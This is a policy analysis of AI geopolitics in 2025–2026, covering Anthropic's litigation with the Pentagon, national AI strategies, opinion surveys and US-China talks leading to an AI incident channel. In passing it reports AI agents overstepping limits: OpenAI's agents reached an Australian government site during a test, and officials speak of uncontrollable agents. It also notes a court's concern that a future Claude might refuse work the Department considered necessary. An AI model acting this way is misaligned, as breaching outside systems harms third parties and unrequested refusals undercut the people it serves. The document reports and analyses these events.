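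The appeals court in Washington disagreed on 25 September, ruling two to one under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority reasoned, the Department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the Department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a company openly enforcing a contract.

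In October, weeks after its own six-month deadline, the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran a week before the announcement, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

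### A security motive for refusing limits

The Department gave security as its reason for rejecting the limits. It also objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations, so it could reject the limits without wanting fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei. The Department gave up a tool that its staff were using in a war, which is some evidence that security was a real motive. But it expected to replace Claude, which weakens that evidence, and Lin's finding of retaliation suggests a political motive as well.

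Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars over its position, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the same court had refused to suspend the label, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The war made the judges more reluctant to interfere at the time when the limits mattered most.

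The limits also applied to only one supplier. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide AI on the Department's classified networks. Michael promised that the Department would never again depend on a single model. A military that can switch suppliers can avoid any restriction that not all of them impose. A law or treaty would be harder to avoid, but the government that wants to be free of the restrictions would have to agree to it.

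### What these wars suggest about the major powers

None of these wars has been between two nuclear-armed states, so they provide no direct test of the theories about AI and nuclear stability. The Iran campaign shows that AI can help a strong air force attack many targets quickly. To disarm a nuclear power, however, an attacker would have to find almost every hidden weapon before the victim could fire. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of this ability because it omits the targets that the attacker never found. The more relevant figure would be the share of Iran's mobile missile launchers that American forces destroyed before they could fire, which Central Command's totals do not include.

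The evidence is more relevant to a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan. If 20 people with software can do what once took 2,000, the side that adopts the software first could do much more damage in the opening days. The Department evidently agrees, as it has made Maven a permanent programme and requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system in the 2027 budget. China's planners cannot inspect Maven, so they must judge it partly from what Palantir and American officials say in public. Exaggerated claims could help sell software and also frighten a rival into building more weapons or striking sooner.

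The wars provide less evidence about the danger of a flash war between automated systems. According to Cooper, people approved the American strikes on Iran. Human approval is a policy, and a government could abandon it if it feared that a rival's machines were faster. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have made human approval a condition of using Claude, but the Department refused to accept that condition.

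## What governments and the public say: strategies, speeches and surveys

When the Defense Department said it feared sabotage by Anthropic, Judge Lin could compare that reason with the Department's emails. Researchers who study the motives of dozens of governments seldom have internal records like these. They rely mostly on published strategies, speeches and opinion surveys, which are easy to collect but often written or answered with an audience in mind.

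### How researchers turn texts into evidence

The simplest method is coding, in which researchers read the documents, draw up a list of goals, and mark which ones appear in each document. The totals show how many governments mention a goal, but a passing mention counts as much as a whole chapter.

In topic modelling, a computer program looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. "Export", "investment" and "start-up" might form one topic, and "attack", "intelligence" and "defence" another. The program estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Researchers can then group documents with similar mixtures, but they still have to decide what the topics mean. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, ran such a program on eight European Union documents and got 227 groups of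 words, about 14% of which were too muddled to interpret.

Topic models can find real differences in emphasis. *Discursive Landscapes and Unsupervised Topic Modeling in IR* (2018) tested one on UN Security Council speeches about Afghanistan, and the model placed China, Russia and Iran close together. But a government may emphasise a subject because it cares about it, because its allies do, or because the document requires it. Golpayegani and colleagues found that EU texts moved from ethics towards enforcement after the EU adopted its AI Act. This may reflect the move from writing guidelines to applying a law more than any change in what European governments wanted.

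Security language is weak evidence of a security motive if governments without one also use it. Suppose 90% of governments with a security motive use such language, and so do 60% of the others, because it helps them win funding. If half of all governments have the motive, hearing a government use the language raises the probability that it has the motive from 50% to only 60%.

### What national strategies emphasise

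Most national AI strategies are mainly about growth and research. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 95 countries had published one. They coded 74 strategies available in English.

| What the strategy includes | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
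| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Only one strategy in five makes national security a goal. Faveri and Bhasin excluded documents about a single sector, such as defence, and they caution that governments may address security elsewhere, as Canada does in its 2026 defence industrial strategy. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found economic competitiveness in 95% of the strategies it examined, while security goals were most prominent in those of the United States, China and aligned nations. A count across all countries may therefore understate how much security matters to the states at the frontier of AI.

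Stated ambition is also a poor guide to what a government can do. The Arab Monetary Fund (2026) compared the AI strategies of 11 Arab countries with a measure of their preparedness for AI, and found that the less prepared countries had higher ambitions. Governments may publish strategies partly to attract investors and donors.

Even ethical language can have a commercial purpose. According to an analysis published by the British International Studies Association (BISA), the EU treats trustworthy AI as a European trademark that helps it compete. A company that sells safer products may want strict rules for the same reason.

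### Whether countries fall into blocs

Commentators often sort countries into an American, a European and a Chinese model. In one version, EU countries form a group that balances competitiveness with social concerns, while the United States and China each stand apart. Early text studies had little material to test this with. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a pioneering study that used topic modelling to group just 12 national strategies, many of which focused on leading in the use of AI for innovation.

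Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and found no such blocs. France and Germany were grouped with Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, while Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden were grouped with the United States. The strategies closest to China's included those of India, Japan and Estonia.

This is good evidence that EU governments do not all write the same kind of strategy. It doesn't show whether they fear AI, because none of the eight themes is security. A government could become much more afraid of AI-designed pathogens without moving on Antoine and Chalmers' map. A country's position also depends on which text Antoine and Chalmers choose. For the United States they used the 2025 AI Action Plan, and they note that a shorter set of legislative proposals from March 2026 would have put the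 country somewhere else.

In *Destined for Balance?*, an article in the journal *Politics and Governance*, Sun and Chen (2025) compare how far the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia centralise AI governance, and look for the conditions behind those choices. They score each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a category, such as countries with strong research capacity, then check whether countries that belong to one category also tend to belong to another.

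Countries with high incomes and strong AI research tended to decentralise. Countries with weak research tended to centralise if they also had high incomes or high ethical risks from data and algorithms. Sun and Chen suggest that countries with strong research spread power to encourage companies and local governments to innovate, while those with weaker research concentrate scarce resources to catch up.

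The finding about decentralisation is fragile and depends too much on one country. When Sun and Chen made their test slightly stricter, high income and strong research were enough only when ethical risk was also high. Much of the inconsistency comes from Singapore, which is rich and has fairly strong research but centralises. Leaving it out would raise the consistency of the pattern from 0.86 to about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

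The measures also have little to do with national security. China ranks as the most decentralised of the eight, partly because Sun and Chen count local AI policies and open models. Many local policies are evidence that Chinese cities are active on AI, but not that they could defy Beijing. The score for ethical risk combines reported incidents with inequalities in internet use, so a country could score highly without facing any AI-assisted attack. The method cannot distinguish whether a rich country gives its companies freedom in order to make them profitable or to keep ahead of a military rival.

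### How Washington and London describe their aims

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, links prosperity to security. Its introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain both economic and military benefits. The plan opens with a statement by President Trump that calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, as quoted in *EU vs US*, an online comparison of the American and European plans.

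Most of the plan's proposals favour speed, such as removing regulations, issuing data centre permits faster and exporting American AI to allies. But the plan also calls for testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for screening orders for synthetic DNA. It therefore reflects a security motive for racing and a smaller one for caution.

Researchers cannot always tell whether a measure is industrial policy or security policy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) classifies the plan's proposal to invest in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, as industrial policy. Interpretability could make American products more reliable and easier to sell, but it might also reveal that a model was hiding a dangerous ability.

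US Vice President JD Vance told other governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It announced the change together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and presented both as part of its plan for economic growth.

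In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre was still responsible for testing AI for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also had to assess the AI of foreign adversaries and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

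Britain kept a reference to danger when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), while the United States dropped it when it renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This probably reflects a difference in what each government wanted to be seen doing, but the institutes' work changed less than their names. Both continued to test for several of the same threats, and AISI's later results on cyberattacks are some of the best public evidence about frontier models.

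Britain's other statements are just as mixed. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a report from a Dutch institute of international relations, describes Britain as "an investment giant with a light regulatory approach" that also has a state-backed security institute. According to Chatham House, the British Strategic Defence Review of 2025 commits the country to innovating "at a wartime pace" and treats advanced AI as essential to future defence. Britain evidently wants investment, better weapons and warning of danger. Testing helps provide that warning without requiring much of the companies Britain hopes to attract.

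### Three aims behind Chinese "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict in official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the European texts and with "robustness" in the American texts, while *anquan* was most closely associated with "stability" in the Chinese texts.

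Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary but govern different things. Europe certifies products, the United States manages the reliability of systems, and China protects social order. They think this makes coordination difficult even when governments sincerely want it.

However, the rankings rest on very few uses of each word. If the 15-word window moved forward one word at a time, a single use of a word would fall within up to 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, which suggests that it was used once. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or about nine uses, and "health" in 975 European ones, or about 65. The European result is much better supported than the other two. The American texts also include President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

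The Chinese association with stability is still plausible because other evidence supports it. Chatham House describes China's approach as focused on regime stability, public safety and control over data and the use of models. It also quotes China's interim rules on generative AI, which place "equal emphasis on development and security". Those rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state.

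*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted themes in Chinese policy documents and found 112 mentions of national strategic development, 98 of technological sovereignty, 86 of security and controllability, and 48 of social governance. Technological sovereignty can serve either economic or security aims, so whether development or security ranks first depends on how one classifies it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, helps separate the different aims. The first version lists several kinds of risk.

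| Aim | A risk listed in the framework |
|---|---|
| National security | AI gives people knowledge for making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or escapes human control |
| Regime security | AI-generated content threatens the country's official ideology |
| Development | Foreign export restrictions cut off chips, software and tools |

The first of these gives China and the United States a common interest, while the third sets them against each other, most obviously over American export controls. Political content is China's own concern, since a model that answers questions about Tiananmen Square does not endanger other countries. Filtering such answers takes Chinese developers time and money but protects no one from a pathogen, so it is good evidence of a regime-security motive.

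Chinese leaders do not make these distinctions. In official doctrine, political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power, is the foundation of national security. When a Chinese official calls AI a security risk, foreign negotiators therefore need to ask which danger the official means.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, presents China's aims to the rest of the world. It calls for testing according to the level of risk and for AI to remain under human control. It also affirms that every country has an equal right to develop AI, opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers, and adopts the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits".

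The principle of shared benefits appeals to countries that cannot build frontier AI, and it commits China to little until China specifies what it will share. It also makes American chip controls look unfair. The initiative's respect for each country's own laws would let the Chinese government keep its political filters. China could therefore support the same text out of concern for safety, growth, influence or regime security.

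### What officials, experts and the public tell pollsters

Pollsters can ask people directly what they fear and what they would give up. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has surveyed both AI experts and the public. Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned another.

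| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% worried more that it would not go far enough |
| Pew, August to October 2024 | 1,013 AI experts in the United States | The same | 56% worried more that it would not go far enough |
| Pew, early 2025 | 28,333 adults in 25 countries | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited |
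| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% would keep the rules, and 9% preferred speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

Experts and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about regulating it. In Pew's American surveys, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Evidently, people can be optimistic about AI and still want stricter rules.

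The Gallup question is the most useful for judging motives because it includes a downside, slower progress. But it leaves out China, and people who accept slower progress at home might change their minds if China were advancing rapidly. A better question would be whether Americans would support limits on both countries, with inspections, and how many hidden violations they would tolerate.

International limits also require people to trust someone to set or enforce them. Pew's 25-country survey found that, in the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The United States and China matter most for restraining frontier AI, but foreigners trust them less than the EU. It might therefore be hard to win support in other countries for an agreement that relied only on the two states' promises.

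Officials' views can differ from those of the people they represent. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed American local policymakers in 2022 and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2025. Most supported government regulation of AI, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. These officials run towns and counties, though, and do not see intelligence about Chinese laboratories or negotiate treaties.

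Pollsters asked all of these questions before the intrusions of 2026, so the public may be more worried now. Even a perfect survey would measure only public pressure on a government. A president may resist voters who want limits, or adopt limits to win votes without sharing the public's fear.

### Who gains from security language

Companies that want fewer rules can also appeal to national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government while it was preparing the Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Amazon argued that open markets and technological dynamism best served economic and security interests. The paper argues that once leadership in AI becomes a matter of national survival, arguing for regulation becomes nearly impossible, even where several policies would be reasonable.

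This is a strong objection to taking companies' warnings at face value, since the companies would profit from the policies they recommend, but it does not show that China is harmless. Lutnick made the reverse accusation, saying that regulators had used national security as a disguise. Both complaints could be justified, because anyone who wants the government to act quickly or leave them alone can make a security argument.

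Critics also worry about who gets to take part in governing AI. In the theory of securitisation, which Guo and Zhang apply to AI, officials turn a problem into a security matter by persuading others that it threatens survival and needs extraordinary measures. Secrecy may follow, and unions, charities and academics may lose their chance to raise other harms. Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias when it put "security" in its name, which fits this pattern.

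However, security language cannot be the main reason strategies exclude the public. Fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded encourage public consultation, so at least 45 do not. Only 15 have national security as a goal, so at least 30 neither encourage consultation nor have security as a goal. Before most of the recent turn to security, Aaronson and Zable (2023) had already criticised national AI strategies in *Missing Persons* for leaving the public out.

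Governments also have reason to call a danger a security problem when it is one. Security ministries have money, secure laboratories and access to intelligence that consumer regulators lack. The Trump administration opposed most talk of AI safety but kept tests for cyber and biological threats, which suggests that the security label helped the tests survive a change of government. Leaving these tests unfunded would not help with bias or job losses, which may also deserve attention.

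The extra money may still go mostly to competing with other countries. In *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, Wang (2025) studies the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and argues that leaders invest more in their state's AI capacity the more sharply they perceive foreign competition. The evidence is not very strong, because Wang chose only countries that had increased their capacity, which excluded any that felt threatened but did nothing. Wang also used official statements to measure both the perception and part of the response.

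Spending plans are better evidence than speeches of how seriously a government takes the security risks of AI. Large data centres and AI exports bring growth, so a government would want them even if AI posed no danger. It would have much less reason to pay for tests of whether AI can help people build weapons, or to make laboratories screen their orders for synthetic DNA.

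## What the United States and China did, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China began talking about the dangers of AI in 2023, let the talks lapse in 2025 and resumed them in 2026. The resumption is the most useful of these changes for judging motives, because a change of leader cannot explain why the United States changed its position. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping led the two countries both before and after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set records in cyber tests. But trade relations were also shifting and an American election was approaching, so comparing the periods before and after the announcement cannot isolate the model's effect.

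### Woodside, Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California, when Joe Biden was president. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and that the talks led to a meeting in Switzerland in 2024.

The Geneva meeting disappointed the Americans. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. This is the American account, and the people who gave it have some reason to blame Beijing for the failure.

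Two former American officials explain China's behaviour differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders were less convinced that AGI was coming, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. He adds that they see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as unaware of the risks as it claimed.

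By the content test, the Americans had a security motive and the Chinese an economic one, but China's interest in advanced chips is also a security matter, because they are important to its armed forces as well as its companies. A government that thinks a rival is using safety to hold it back also has a security reason to object. These talks did not follow an AI disaster, so governments can start talking without one.

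In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, a broader limit that would also exclude AI that only advises. The statement addressed a danger and offered neither side any trade, which suggests a security motive. But it required almost no change from either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and it included no inspections. Biden was also about to leave office.

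### Why China kept raising chips

The controls that Chinese officials complained about in Geneva date from October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Over the next two years, it added more chips, machines and Chinese companies to the restrictions. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay that strongly criticises the controls, traces them partly to compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI development by controlling the hardware. Researchers first worried about misuse by anyone, and American policymakers later concentrated on China.

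In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. The essay puts the cost of the whole policy to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate comes from an opponent of the policy, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the cost of any talks. Judged by cost, the controls are the best evidence that Washington will give up income for security. But they were meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and they did not require American developers to slow down. Chip makers lost sales, while American AI developers may even have gained from China's shortage of chips.

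The United States has applied the controls inconsistently. By late 2026 it was licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 it had blocked a year and a half earlier. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. An economic motive explains the licences better than fear of Chinese AI does, although keeping China dependent on American chips could also serve national security.

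The essay argues that these controls rule out any international system of AI safety that includes China. The Geneva talks are some evidence that the controls make cooperation harder. But China agreed to new talks in 2026 while the controls remained, which weakens the claim that they rule out such a system.

### The lapse in 2025

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but by his account they preferred a laissez-faire approach and showed little interest. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety. But China introduced its own network of AI safety organisations at a closed meeting there, according to the Cairo Review essay.

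Washington and Beijing still bargained over the materials and equipment that AI depends on. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists promises China made at a summit in South Korea that autumn. China would lift export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need, and end its retaliation against American chip companies. A general breakdown in contact therefore does not explain the lapse in AI talks. Trump's administration did not consider AI safety worth negotiating about.

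### From Mythos to the summer's incidents

That had begun to change by May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals about Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. A senior American official said before the trip that the White House wanted one but had not decided what form it should take.

Mythos gave China two reasons to talk. The model might help attackers break into Chinese networks, and it showed how far ahead American companies were. Remler said it had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that leaders of China's top laboratories complained of too little computing power. A government in that position might both fear the technology and hope that talks would slow American companies down. Some American policymakers suspect China of the second motive, because they think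 it won concessions in earlier negotiations over trade and hacking by presenting itself as the weaker party.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that almost no US policymakers favoured formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. In April, the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an "industrial scale", though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

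The summit took place from 13 to 15 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft sales, farm exports and two new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The leaders probably discussed AI, but they were not yet alarmed enough to publish a commitment on it.

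In June, foreign users briefly lost access to Anthropic's models. Cutting off access can keep a dangerous capability from attackers, but it also reminds other countries that they depend on an American supplier. The episode was too short to show which effect mattered more, or how much income the United States would give up to restrict a model for longer.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July, and the later discovery that OpenAI's agents had reached an Australian government site, showed that an American company's test could affect outside organizations. The next victim might be a Chinese ministry, and that possibility strengthened the case for a channel between the United States and China in a way that Mythos's test scores could not.

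### The September agreement

On 20 September in New York, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover chip controls, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

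Bessent told reporters that the two countries needed "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He later said these threats included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. All of these could harm both countries, and an agreement about them would not open any markets.

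However, the negotiators were mostly economic officials. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Greer and his Chinese counterpart, Li Chenggang, negotiate trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussion within economic and trade consultations. Both governments may have seen AI as one more item to bargain over, or the trade officials may just have been the ones with a working relationship.

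By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two leaders had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists these seventh of eight. The document does not limit AI development or require models to be tested.

The two governments publicly used different names for their AI talks. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's list calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

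Xi's remarks at the White House suggest a mix of motives. According to Hindustan Times' *Respect, fairness, reciprocity*, he wanted AI to remain under human supervision and the two countries to prevent its misuse. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, which would benefit China more because it has fewer advanced chips.

The agreement came two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but this timing is weaker evidence of a security motive than it first appears. Trump had already invited Xi in May to visit Washington on 24 September, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). The incidents may explain why AI was on the agenda, but the date of the agreement followed from the planned visit.

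### What the incident channel would cover

Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

American specialists have suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected that it would take something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command.

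Triolo's trigger might have required the United States to report a good number of cases from 2026 if they had involved Chinese computers, while Chan's might have required no reports, since no recorded case caused that kind of damage. A low threshold would give each side practice using the channel, but companies would also have to reveal more of their failures to a rival.

A message is also useful only if the other side believes it. Suppose a Chinese AI agent shuts down an American hospital, and officials in Washington think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident. Suppose also that Beijing would report 90% of real accidents but would claim that 30% of deliberate attacks were accidents. A call from Beijing would then raise the probability of an accident to about 56%, which would do little to calm a crisis. If Beijing had to supply records that were hard to fake, and could therefore pass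 off only 5% of attacks as accidents, the call would raise the probability to about 89%.

The published September outcomes do not mention such records. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Those steps would be burdensome, so taking them would be much better evidence of a security motive than the agreement itself.

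By mid-November, more than seven weeks after the September summit, the channel was still not working, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. The two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. People familiar with the talks did not say what was causing the delay. A dispute over secrets or a lack of urgency could explain it.

### A chip rule and a summit in the same week

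In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would advance at the coming summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He wanted the two countries to show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, gives the date as 15 November, while Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, gives it as 16 November. Under the earlier rules, Chinese developers could sometimes rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Data centre owners will lose some customers under the new rule, and American chip sales may fall, so the rule passes the cost test and, like the earlier controls, is evidence of a security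 motive for racing.

The United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, also signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains on 15 November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology. The text does not name China, but China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". The signatories also promised to protect private investment and growth, so the declaration covers economics as well as security.

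Trump and Xi still held their summit on 19 November, meeting for about an hour. Bessent later told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his words alongside the Chinese account, in which Xi said only that AI should remain under human control. The Chinese account does not mention armed forces, so Chinese officials could plausibly deny having made a specifically military promise.

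Even Bessent's version would allow much automation, because nobody has said which actions count as major or how much a human must do. Neither government has explained how the other could verify compliance. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had refused to let Anthropic's contract forbid lethal autonomous warfare. Trump may sincerely want a human to make such decisions, but his administration has avoided giving anyone else the power to enforce that.

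Before the summit, American, Chinese and Russian officials did some preparation for a wider nuclear agreement, discussing the role of AI in nuclear command and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* relays this from the *South China Morning Post*, whose source said that Beijing saw progress on nuclear issues as a way to stabilise relations with Washington. On that account, AI safety was partly a way to improve relations.

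It is unclear whether the new dialogue has formally met. Both governments had planned a session in or by November, and officials prepared further AI talks around the Shenzhen summit. The accounts of the summit describe a conversation between the two presidents but mention neither a separate session of the dialogue nor the opening of the incident channel.

The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said around the start of the month that Xi planned to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*.

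### Trade at the same meetings

Trade was on the agenda whenever the two leaders met, so their results on trade can be compared with their results on AI.

| Summit | Main economic outcomes | Outcomes on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, autumn 2025 | Chinese promises on rare earths and on American chip companies | None announced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, boards for trade and investment | None announced |
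| Washington, September 2026 | Lower tariffs planned on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, a longer trade truce | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No further progress announced on the tariff cuts | An unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions |

The four summits give little support to the idea that one government cooperated on AI in exchange for trade concessions, though four are too few to establish a pattern. Under such an exchange, the most generous trade deals should have come with the most AI commitments. But the largest purchases came in May without any commitment on AI, and the AI commitments came later, when there was less to announce on trade.

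Trade could still have encouraged the two countries to talk about AI. Their tariff truce was due to end on 10 November. During Xi's visit in September they extended it to 10 January 2027, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). Both sides wanted the visit to go well, and agreeing to talk about AI would have made that easier. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the White House's summary, shows that the United States was also still trying to secure supplies of rare earths.

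### Limits that neither side would accept

The September agreement did not make Trump more willing to slow American companies down. Sedensky reports that he has resisted calls to do so because he says it would help China catch up. His reasoning matches the race example, in which fear of defeat makes restraint harder. Still, VOA reports that in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

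China's government does not want a slowdown either. In his speech at the White House, Xi compared healthy competition to a race in which the two countries keep catching up with each other. A pause would keep China behind, with fewer advanced chips, unless the United States paused first or for longer.

At home, Trump has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The accord followed a summer of incidents and deals with safety, so two of the tests suggest a security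 motive. The cost test does not, because a company can stop complying whenever the rules become expensive.

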